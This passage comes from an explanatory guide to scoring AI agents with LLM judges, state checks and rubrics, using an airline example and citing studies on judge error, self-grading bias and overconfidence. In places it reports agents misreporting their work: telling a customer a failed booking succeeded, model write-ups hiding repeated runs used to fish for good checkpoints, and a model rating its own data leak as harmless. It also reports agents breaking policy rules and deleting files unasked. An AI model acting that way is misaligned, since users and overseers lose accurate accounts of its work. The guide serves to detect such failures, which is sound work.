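This small model caught all 200 faults, whereas Im's judges failed to notice forbidden writes. Im's judges had the harder task, because they had to reach an overall verdict on conversations in which real agents made their own mistakes under a complicated policy. Mohammadi's agent followed a fixed six-step script, each faulty run had one fault, and the prompt described the types of fault to look for. Judges seem to do better with narrow questions about specific steps, although no experiment has isolated this explanation. The choice of model also matters, since a smaller model with the same step-by-step instructions flagged all 100 clean runs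 as faulty.

Procedural lapses appear to be common in episodes that pass an outcome check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined the database changes that a standard agent made in successful τ²-Bench-style episodes. The agent skipped a lookup required by the policy before 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% of those in retail tasks. These figures depend on the automatic guards that determined which lookups were necessary. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls an episode a corrupt success if the agent completes the task by breaking rules. Its method found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). Because this range is wide and studies define violations differently, the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

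A state check does catch the reverse problem, where the agent reports success but the database is wrong. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, therefore scores the reply and the database together. In one case, the agent clearly reported success, and the user had no reason to suspect that the system had recorded something else.

An agent can also do everything right and still fail. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the right product but meets a login page before it can add the product to the cart. It gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. When the paper's judge was applied to a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the agent succeeded on 63.5% of tasks by process and 39.9% by outcome. The outcome figure is closer to what users would experience. The difference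 suggests that many failures had causes outside the agent's control, which improving the agent would not fix.

Process scoring becomes harmful when it accepts only one of several valid routes. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the tools in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool and flagged none of the clean runs. But on episodes from a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original checker had passed. The airline should therefore require a particular step only where its policy does, such as confirming a passenger's identity before changing a booking. The agent can search for flights in any order.

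Some violations should also override the rest of the score. An agent that earns nine points out of ten but reveals another passenger's address should not simply receive 90%. *Beyond Task Completion* uses gates, which prevent any episode with a serious violation from counting as a success.

### Designing the criteria

A judge that gives a single overall score has to weigh many things at once, and developers learn little from the score about what went wrong. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a separate judge for each criterion, such as whether the agent's plan was good, whether it followed the plan, and whether it called its tools properly. They tested these judges on a benchmark of recorded runs of a research agent, in which experts had already marked the errors. On the half of the runs held back for testing, the separate judges together identified 95% of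 the 281 errors and located 86%. A single judge from the benchmark's makers identified 55% and located 49%.

Splitting the criteria may not account for the whole difference, because Jia and colleagues had also refined their prompts on the other half of the runs and added worked examples from it. The comparison also counts only the errors that experts had marked, so it doesn't show how often the judges flagged steps that were fine. Several judges have more chances to raise a false alarm than one does. False alarms matter less in debugging, where a developer reads the judges' comments, than in calculating a success rate where a flag from any judge marks the episode as failed.

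Rosset and colleagues used a model to write a rubric for each task, and they found several ways in which such rubrics go wrong.

- The model invents requirements that the task never mentioned, which lowers the score of an agent that did what the user asked. They call these phantom criteria.
- One mistake costs points several times over. Suppose the airline's rubric gives one point each for finding the right reservation, choosing the right date, quoting the right fee and sending a confirmation. If every criterion assumes the right reservation, an agent that picks the wrong one scores 0 out of 4. If the criteria are independent, it can score 3. (It fails on outcome either way.)
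- Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when organic are unavailable, the rubric should score only the case that arose.
- A model that writes the rubric while looking at the trajectory tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues therefore generate the rubric from the task alone and score the trajectory in a separate step.

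Their process score is

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

and a separate outcome judgment asks whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Because a rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong, the judge also makes a separate pass to look for unrequested side effects, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

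Outside annotators labelled 106 trajectories to test the design. The new judge passed 8% of the true failures, compared with 60% for the older WebVoyager judge and 40% for another called WebJudge. When Rosset and colleagues upgraded the older judges to the same model, GPT-5.2, these rates fell to 28% and 26%, so the model explains only part of the improvement. The new judge was also strict enough to fail 31% of the true successes, but it still agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues credit the rubric design with roughly half of their gain during development, though they describe this estimate as anecdotal.

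Developers can also learn scoring criteria from labelled episodes. Wherever the criteria come from, judges have biases that good wording alone may not remove. An agent may also favour its own work when judging it.

A program and a judge can both score the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks that all have a state check. Only 30 also have a yes-or-no question for a judge about something the database can't show, such as whether the agent avoided disclosing a hotel's confidential classification. The judge's answer supplements the state check and can't overrule it.

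The airline can divide its scoring in a similar way. A state check determines whether the booking is right, a program reads the tool log for mandatory steps, and a judge answers specific questions about the conversation. The developers should keep these results separate even if they also combine them into one verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that comparing the database with its goal state catches errors that judges miss but doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

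| What must be measured | Suitable scorer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the right records changed | State check | Skipped steps, false statements to the customer, and valid end states that nobody foresaw |
| Whether the agent changed something when it should have refused | Rule that compares expected changes with actual ones | Expected changes with the wrong content or at the wrong time |
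| Whether the agent took a mandatory step | Program that reads the tool log | Steps that call for interpretation |
| Whether the agent followed a policy that needs interpretation | Judge with a specific question about each requirement | Subtle violations if it is lenient; if it is strict, it fails correct episodes |
| Whether the customer received the right information | Text match for fixed figures, otherwise a judge with the correct facts | Text match: correct answers in other words. Judge: some invented promises |
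| Whether a document, slide deck or piece of web research is right | Agentic judge with read-only access | Evidence it doesn't look for or misreads |
| Whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure | Process score alongside an outcome score | Causes that the trajectory doesn't record |
| Where an episode went wrong | Separate judges for separate criteria | Problems outside the criteria; it may also raise false alarms |

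## When an agent grades its own work

The agent itself is the easiest judge to set up. The airline could end each conversation with one message asking the agent whether it handled the request correctly, then count the answers. Self-grading can take three forms, which differ in how much the judge shares with the agent.

- Same context: the agent gives its verdict in the session where it acted, with everything it wrote still in its input.
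- Fresh copy: a new session of the same model receives the task and the result, without the earlier session.
- Same family: a different model from the same developer, perhaps a larger or newer one, gives the verdict.

There are two main arguments for self-grading. Checking can be easier than doing, as a completed Sudoku takes moments to verify but may take a long search to find. An agent that judges in the same context also already has every tool result and abandoned attempt available. The argument against is that whatever caused a failure may still be present when the agent checks. If the airline's agent misreads the fare rules and cancels a ticket it shouldn't, it will probably misread them again when it reviews the cancellation.

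The first argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of questions. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with specialist science or general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Deciding whether a cancellation was allowed looks more like these knowledge questions, because the judge has to apply the same policy as the agent.

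### How missed failures inflate the score

Suppose the airline's agent truly succeeds in 60% of its 400 episodes, and the judge passes 90% of those successes. The success rate it reports then depends on how many failures it misses:

reported rate = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × share of failures missed

| Failures missed | True passes | False passes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 216 | 32 | 62% |
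| 60% | 216 | 96 | 78% |

The first judge's estimate is close to the true success rate partly by luck, because the 24 successes it wrongly fails offset most of its 32 false passes. The second judge's estimate is 18 percentage points too high. A judge that missed 92% of failures, as Im's did, would report a 91% success rate.

A lenient judge also understates improvement. If the agent's true success rate rises by 10 points, the measured rise is 7 points with the first judge and 3 with the second.

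Self-grading adds a further problem because a new version of the agent is also a new judge. Suppose the old version succeeds at 60% of tasks and wrongly passes 20% of its failures, while the new one succeeds at 50% and wrongly passes 60% of its failures. If both correctly pass 90% of their successes, the reported success rate rises from 62% to 75% even though the agent has become worse.

### Overconfidence

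Models tend to overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Fresh copies of each model estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. One copy did this before the work began, one after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and one after being told to look for bugs in the patch.

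| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were too high, and they also failed to separate good patches from bad ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. A standard measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they rated a patch after reading it. They scored slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.64, when they gave estimates before starting work, perhaps because seeing a plausible patch raises a model's confidence. With only 100 tasks, those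 differences could be due to chance.

Looking for bugs helped in some cases. One patch to a library catalogue added a field to the list of data the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field and gave the patch a 25% chance, and it did fail. Across all the models, looking for bugs cut the share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of being right from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

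For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches almost equally, so the model got no better at telling them apart. Applying a simple statistical correction to the original estimates produced better calibration than the instruction did. Gemini and Claude seemed to get better at separating successes from failures, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

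Doubts during the work were no more useful. A quarter of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58%. By three quarters, it had fallen to 17%, and it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded.

These results apply to judges that only read. Kaddour and colleagues didn't let the reviewers run code, so that they couldn't look up the test results. A coding agent can often run tests, but the airline's agent has no equivalent way to check whether it followed the policy.

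### Judging in the same context

Starting a new session is the easiest remedy. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Self-Attribution Bias* by showing a model the same action both as part of its own earlier output and, in a new session, as material from the user.

On patches for SWE-bench, an older and easier set of programming tasks, the model separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly when it rated them in a new session (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated a patch in the response that produced it, and 0.92 when it did so one turn later. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. In a simulation where the model could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new session but 0 in the session where the leak occurred. The opposite pattern was five to ten times rarer.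 Allowing the models to reason more did not consistently help.

The effect was much weaker when the action really came from another model or a person. A self-review prompt may therefore work well when developers test it on stored examples but miss failures in service, where the agent reviews what it has just done. The airline would have to test self-review on its agent's own live conversations.

Whether naming the author matters is less clear. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something had little effect by itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the labels "self" and "other" raised and lowered scores, regardless of who had made the selection under review. Their task had no correct answer, which may have given the labels more influence. Developers can avoid the question by leaving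 the author out of the prompt.

Starting a new session can't make a model better at spotting difficult mistakes. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were all fresh copies, and they did little better than guessing. The tasks in that study were harder, with solutions averaging 107 changed lines across about four files.

### Whether models favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could recognize their own summaries of news articles, and that better recognition correlated with stronger self-preference. A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes such findings harder to interpret. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent quality score from the score a judge gives its own answer.

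*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) describes a second difficulty. A model that gets a question wrong often can't tell right answers from wrong ones on that question, so it may vote for its own wrong answer even if it isn't biased toward itself.

1. Find questions where the judge's own answer is wrong or worse than a rival's.
2. Measure how often the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's.
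3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also did worse than the rival, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first. What remains is self-preference.

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave 54% of the vote to its own wrong answers and 34% to other models' wrong answers. Subtracting the second figure as a baseline leaves 20 percentage points of self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B showed no self-preference, with 33% for its own wrong answers and 38% for other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting this baseline. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 news experiment, GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for its own.

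On general-knowledge questions, the remainder grew steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the 10.4% may not hold today. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested newer models on medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. That comparison controls for quality as the panel saw it, but not for the judge's own preferences. A model that prefers cautious answers will write cautious answers and then rank them highly, even if it doesn't recognize them as its own.

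Kaddour and colleagues checked whether self-preference could explain the overconfidence in their study. On 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini, so some of the difference may be deserved. Both models overestimated both sets of patches, which means self-preference can't be the main cause.

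### Agreement with whatever the judge sees

A more general leniency explains more of the false passes. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call it agreement bias, a judge's tendency to approve the behaviour it is evaluating. They gave judges about 1,300 trajectories from web and desktop tasks, showing the screenshots and actions but not the agent's own text. They took the right verdicts from the benchmarks' checking programs, some of which they had corrected.

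Hiding the agent's explanation did not remove the bias. Judges passed clear failures and wrote reasons to justify passing them. In one case, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind and bought the first search result. The bias appeared under 28 different scoring formats. On the web tasks, taking a majority vote of several verdicts raised the share of failures caught from 47% to only 48%.

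Using a judge from a different model family didn't eliminate missed failures either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also powered the web agent, missed 45% of failures across the two benchmarks, while Qwen3-32B, from another developer, missed 43%. The judge's ability seemed to matter more than whether its model was related to the agent's.

In Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, the judge first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a good attempt would involve. It then receives the trajectory and judges it using that description. This follows the same logic as Rosset and colleagues' rule of writing the rubric before looking at the trajectory.

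| Judge | Failures missed, ordinary judging | Failures missed, two steps | Successes passed, ordinary judging | Successes passed, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

The two judges in the airline example are realistic, since GPT-5 missed about a fifth of failures and GPT-4.1 Mini missed three fifths. If an agent truly succeeded 60% of the time, the second step would lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimate of that rate from 74% to 62%.

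The two-step judges also failed more of the runs that the checking programs counted as successes, but some of those verdicts are defensible. The checking programs pass an agent that buys the first result if it happens to be the cheapest, while the stricter judge fails the agent for never comparing prices.

### Errors that the agent and the judge share

Suppose 100 of the airline agent's 160 failures come from one misreading of the fare rules, and the other 60 are unrelated mistakes. A copy of the agent acting as judge shares the misreading, so it passes all 100. If it also misses 20% of the other 60, it passes 112 of the 160 failures, or 70%. A judge without the misreading that misses 20% of all the failures passes only 32. Having three copies vote wouldn't help with the 100, because all three misread the same rule.

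Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern by having models check their own answers, answers from the same family and answers from other families. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

The gain is the improvement from generating answers until the judge accepts one. For the airline, the judge that misses 20% of failures is right about 216 of its 248 passes, which gives a precision of 87% and a gain of 27 points. The judge that misses 60% of failures has a precision of 69% and a gain of 9 points.

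The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. The more alike two models' answers were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Models with extensive reasoning training gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

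Part of the difference between families may come from which answers each checker received. A strong model checking its own answers faces a strong model's mistakes, which may be subtle, while across families it also checks much weaker models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that how easily a checker can detect errors depends on the ability of the model that wrote the answer, and that a larger checker may not help when the writer is strong. The experiments also used single questions, not agent episodes. Still, choosing a capable judge from another family is a sensible precaution.

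The new judge should also come from a different model family than the agent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, including one that used rubrics. Agreement between models from different families doesn't prove much either. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted success or failure on each task before work began. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models acted as reviewers and looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

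### Evidence in place of the agent's account

An agent's report on its own work can mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of graphics processor time to invent a method of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable's achieved none.

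Fable's and Sol's write-ups both suggested success. But the models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one gets a good score by chance. Fable wrote in its working record that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. The write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. A judge that read only the write-ups would have had little reason to object. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' records.

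This complicates the advice to hide the agent's explanation from the judge. A persuasive summary can sway the judge, but the record of the agent's work may contain the only sign that a result is unsound. Developers can give the judge the underlying evidence, such as a list of every training run, and have it check the summary's claims against that evidence.

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, went further and withheld the trajectory from the judge altogether. Their benchmark has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. For each criterion in a task's rubric, the judge sees the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made, and the criterion, and answers "met" or "not met". On 747 human-labelled verdicts, it correctly passed 208 of the 212 criteria that agents had met and wrongly passed 7 of the 535 that they had not, so it missed 1.3% of failures.

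Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and also the top-ranked agent, scoring 24.0%, one point ahead of GPT-5.2. Vidgen and colleagues therefore checked its verdicts on its own work and found one false pass among 84 criteria, a rate similar to that for the other agents. This is reassuring, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

We can't credit all of this accuracy to hiding the trajectory from the judge, because Vidgen and colleagues did not report a comparison with a judge that could read it. Experts had also written narrow criteria, and many tasks require a specific figure, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. When the criterion states the right figure, the judge only has to compare it with the agent's answer. The judge doesn't need the knowledge that the agent lacked, so a shared misunderstanding is much less likely to cause a false pass.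 The airline can do the same by giving the judge the correct fee and asking whether the agent quoted it, rather than whether it handled the fee correctly.

Narrow criteria leave other behaviour unexamined. In 36 of the 30,720 APEX-Agents episodes, the agent deleted files without being asked to. The log of changes can show a deletion, but a criterion about a price-to-earnings ratio gives the judge no grounds to fail the episode for it. Vidgen and colleagues counted the deletions separately. The airline's state check would catch the equivalent, an unrequested change to a booking.

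## Testing the judge before relying on it

Vidgen and colleagues know how often their judge is wrong because they compared 747 of its verdicts with human labels. The airline can't use their error rate for its own judge, because the judges described so far missed between 1% and 92% of failures, depending on the model, the prompt and the tasks. The airline has to measure its judge on its own agent's conversations, and measure it again whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

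### Labelling a sample of episodes

The basic test compares the judge's verdicts with those of people on the same episodes.

1. Draw the sample from every agent or version under comparison, from easy and hard tasks, and from episodes the judge passed as well as those it failed. A sample of failures alone, like Dong and colleagues', can't reveal false passes.
2. Have two people label each episode independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which version of the agent they are reading.
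3. Measure how often the two agree before they discuss anything. If they often disagree, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone tests a judge on it.
4. Let them settle their differences, and treat the result as the truth.
5. Calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, for each agent and each type of task.

Step 5 must weight the counts if the sample has a different proportion of passes and fails from the full set. Suppose the airline labels 60 of the judge's 240 passes and 60 of its 160 fails, and people find 48 true successes among the passes and 6 among the fails. Each sampled pass represents 4 episodes and each sampled fail about 2.7. The scaled counts are 192 true passes, 48 false passes, 16 false fails and 144 true fails. The sensitivity is 192 / 208, or 92%, and the specificity is 144 / 192, or 75%. The raw counts would have given 89% and 82%, making the judge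 look stricter than it is.

With a sample of this size, the specificity could easily be wrong by 10 points in either direction, and the figures for a single type of task will be rougher still. Developers who reword the judge's prompt after reading its mistakes also need fresh episodes for the final measurement. (The two rates can later be used to correct the agent's success rate.)

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure in *AgentRewardBench* for agents that operate websites. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories, recording whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. When the screenshots weren't enough, the experts could open the website. A second person labelled one agent's trajectories on one of the five benchmarks, and the two labels for success matched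 89.3% of the time. A judge that agreed with these labels much more often than that would probably be reproducing one annotator's habits.

### Why plain agreement misleads

The simplest summary of such a test is the share of episodes on which the judge and the labels agree, but this can be badly misleading when most episodes fail. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 62 τ-bench episodes, only 10 of which passed the state check.

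| Scorer | True passes | False passes | False fails | True fails | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every episode | 0 | 0 | 10 | 52 | 84% | 0% | 100% |
| Judge, generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 8 | 43 | 73% | 20% | 83% |
| Judge, generic rubric plus four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | 7 | 35 | 61% | 30% | 67% |
| Judge, rubric learned from labelled episodes | 2 | 6 | 8 | 46 | 77% | 20% | 88% |

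A scorer that fails everything without reading it agrees with the state check most often. The judge with the generic rubric agrees with it 73% of the time, but it passes 20% of the successes and 17% of the failures, so its verdict is almost no help in telling whether the agent succeeded. Its Cohen's kappa is 0.03, barely better than chance. The judge was a small model, with 7 billion parameters, that had also produced the trajectories.

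Precision, the share of the judge's passes that are true successes, has a related problem because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. A judge with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 85% has a precision of 70% if 30% of episodes succeed, but 89% if 60% succeed. Precision measured on a hard benchmark will therefore be too low for an agent that usually succeeds, and precision measured on an easy benchmark will be too high for an agent that usually fails.

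### Judges that overstate success and rules that understate it

Lù and colleagues compared 12 judges, mainly on precision, and none reached 70%. The best, GPT-4o reading a text description of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% sensitivity. The benchmarks' own checking rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but missed 44% of the successes. In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered correctly in a full sentence, but this was marked as a failure because the rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

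The two kinds of scorer therefore missed in opposite directions, as the success rates on WebArena show.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The size of the error matters less than the fact that it differs between agents. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, and so placed Qwen ahead. The rules placed Qwen ahead too, while the experts preferred GPT-4o by 9 points. With fewer than 100 tasks, narrow gaps between agents may be chance, but a developer who saw the judge and the rules agree would have been confident of the wrong order. (Self-preference can't explain the judge's ranking, since it demoted the agent built on its own model.)

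Accuracy also varied with the type of task. The same GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena's basic office tasks and 63.0% on the longer ones in its successor, WorkArena++. A judge that is adequate for one question may also be useless for another. When GPT-4o mini reported side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time. The airline would therefore need to test its judge separately on each question.

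Many of the false passes occurred because the judge relied on the agent's account. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. Another user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described a completed purchase.

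These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones have done better on similar work. Rosset and colleagues' judge, built on GPT-5.2, wrongly passed only 8% of the true failures in its test. That test used different trajectories from AgentRewardBench, so the judge's score there could differ. A newer model can still judge poorly. Im found that GPT-5.6 Sol, once given the policy, marked most of the correct airline and retail episodes as failures.

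### Damaging a correct episode

Some tests of a judge need no human labels, which are slow to produce. Developers take a trajectory they know to be correct, damage a copy in a known way, and check whether the judge prefers the original. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine alterations for agents' trajectories.

- Three change a tool call's inputs: a wrong value, a missing required value, or a meaningless extra one.
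- Two change which tools appear: a real tool's name replaced by another's, or a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
- One alters the result a tool returned.
- Two remove material: an intermediate step, or everything after the midpoint.
- One adds repeated steps, so the worse trajectory is also the longer one.

KC reports no results for these nine. The published measurements come from text answers, with one small judge (a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B) and ten good answers in each of four languages. The worse versions came from damaging these answers in five ways, such as deleting sentences and altering numbers. The judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

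| Language | Chose the original | Advantage of being shown first | Chose the padded answer | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | +7 points | 7.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | +9 points | 25.0% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | −4 points | 17.5% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | −8 points | 17.5% | 48% |

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the first (or second) of two items, so it doesn't affect judges that read one trajectory at a time. Averaged over all pairs, the bias looks mild here, but swapping the order changed the verdict on a third of the Hindi pairs and half of the Swahili ones. The judge leaned towards the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, and those errors largely cancel in the average. Developers who compare two trajectories should therefore run both orders and check how often the verdict changes.

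Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer material regardless of its quality. The padded answers here only repeated sentences, so choosing one was always a mistake. The difference between English and Hindi is 3 verdicts out of 40 against 10 out of 40, which is suggestive at best. KC also combines the measurements into one score:

reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))

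Here v is the share of padded answers the judge chose. The last factor lowers the score only when v exceeds one half, so Hindi scores highest (0.714) despite having the worst length bias. The separate figures are more useful than the combined score.

In Quinn and colleagues' sample, the generic judge passed 5 of the 18 failures among the shortest conversations and none of the 17 among the longest. This result comes from one small judge on one benchmark, but it is a reason to measure length bias on trajectories instead of assuming that longer ones get more undeserved passes.

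An agent can skip a step or send a meaningless extra input and still change the right booking, so a damaged trajectory isn't always a failed episode. To test a judge that gives passes and fails, the developers need damage that alters the outcome. Editing the text alone can also leave contradictions that reveal the damage. If the airline changes the reservation number in a cancellation request but leaves the tool's reply as it was, the judge may notice the mismatch without recognizing that the agent cancelled the wrong booking. Rerunning the altered request in the environment avoids this mismatch.

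The test also needs undamaged copies, and copies with harmless edits such as a reworded greeting. Without them, a judge that objects to everything would get a perfect score. The smaller of Mohammadi's two models would have got one, even though it flagged every clean run. Even with these copies, the results show only whether the judge notices the errors the developers thought of. Developers still need human labels to learn how it handles the mistakes real agents make.

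### Four checks in one validation

*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) combines several such tests. Its agents answer questions about videos, and a judge scores how well each agent gathered its evidence. For every question, the judge has a list of milestones, the facts an agent must establish to justify the answer. The judge gives up to 2 points on each of five aspects, such as whether the agent covered the milestones and whether its conclusion follows from them. The final score is the average divided by 2, which puts it between 0 and 1. An and colleagues checked the judge in four ways.

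1. They compared its scores for right and wrong answers, using 600 trajectories and three judge models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave trajectories with right answers 0.92 on average and those with wrong answers 0.46. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed gaps of about 0.36 and 0.37. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98.
2. They changed the judge and its wording. Any two of the three models differed by 0.10 to 0.11 per trajectory on average. A paraphrased rubric moved the scores by no more than 0.036.
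3. They tried to fool it. Fifty invented trajectories stated the right answer confidently but contained no evidence, and they averaged 0.10, against 0.76 for genuine ones. When the researchers removed all the evidence for one milestone from a genuine trajectory, the score fell by 0.41, and in 73% of cases the judge marked down exactly that milestone.
4. They compared it with people. Two of the authors rated 100 trajectories without knowing which system had produced them. The correlation with the judge's overall scores was 0.77, and for the separate aspects it ranged from 0.39 to 0.75.

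The third check is the most convincing, because a judge that rewarded fluent writing would have failed it. The first is weaker than it looks, because some milestones contain the fact that determines the answer, such as the model code an agent should have read off a laptop. The judge never received the answer key, but it can often work out which answer is right from these milestones.

The fourth check lacks a figure for how well the two raters agreed with each other, so a reader can't tell whether 0.77 is close to the best possible. A correlation also doesn't give an error rate. The airline could copy all four checks, but its judge gives passes and fails, so it should report sensitivity and specificity in the fourth.

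### Improving a rubric from labelled episodes

Labelled episodes can also improve the judge. Quinn and colleagues kept the judge's model fixed and had a model rewrite the judge's rubric, using labels from the benchmark's state check.

1. They divided 173 τ-bench episodes into 85 for training, 26 for choosing between rubrics and 62 for the final test, keeping all the episodes of a task in the same group.
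2. The judge scored a batch of four training episodes with a generic rubric.
3. A model read the episodes the judge got wrong, along with the correct labels, and rewrote the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure.
4. The judge applied the new rubric to the 26 selection episodes, and promising versions went into a pool for further revision.
5. After about 200 judge calls, the researchers froze the rubric with the highest agreement. It matched the state check on 20 of the 26 episodes, compared with 17 for the generic one.
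6. The judge applied the frozen rubric once to each test episode.

The learned rubric had five criteria, including that the agent must find and verify the customer's order and complete the request with the customer's confirmation. On the test episodes, false passes fell from 9 to 6 of the 52 failures. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many, and a difference of three episodes could easily be chance (p = 0.248). On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

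In all three improvements on τ-bench, the agent sounded as if it had succeeded. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. The judge with the learned rubric correctly marked the episode as a failure, but it cited the criterion about verifying the customer's identity, so a developer reading the reason would have looked for the wrong fault.

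The judge still passed only 2 of the 10 successes, so the new rubric made a poor judge slightly stricter. This may be partly because the training procedure selects rubrics by plain agreement. When about 85% of the episodes are failures, a rubric that fails everything scores well. Selecting by the average of sensitivity and specificity would remove that advantage. A stronger judge might also make better use of the criteria, but Quinn and colleagues tested only the small model.

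The method suits the airline because its generated tasks already come with correct end states. The developers can learn a rubric from those episodes and apply it to real conversations, which have no state check. They would still need people to label some of the real conversations, since signs that predict success with simulated passengers may not predict it with real ones.

### Using several judges

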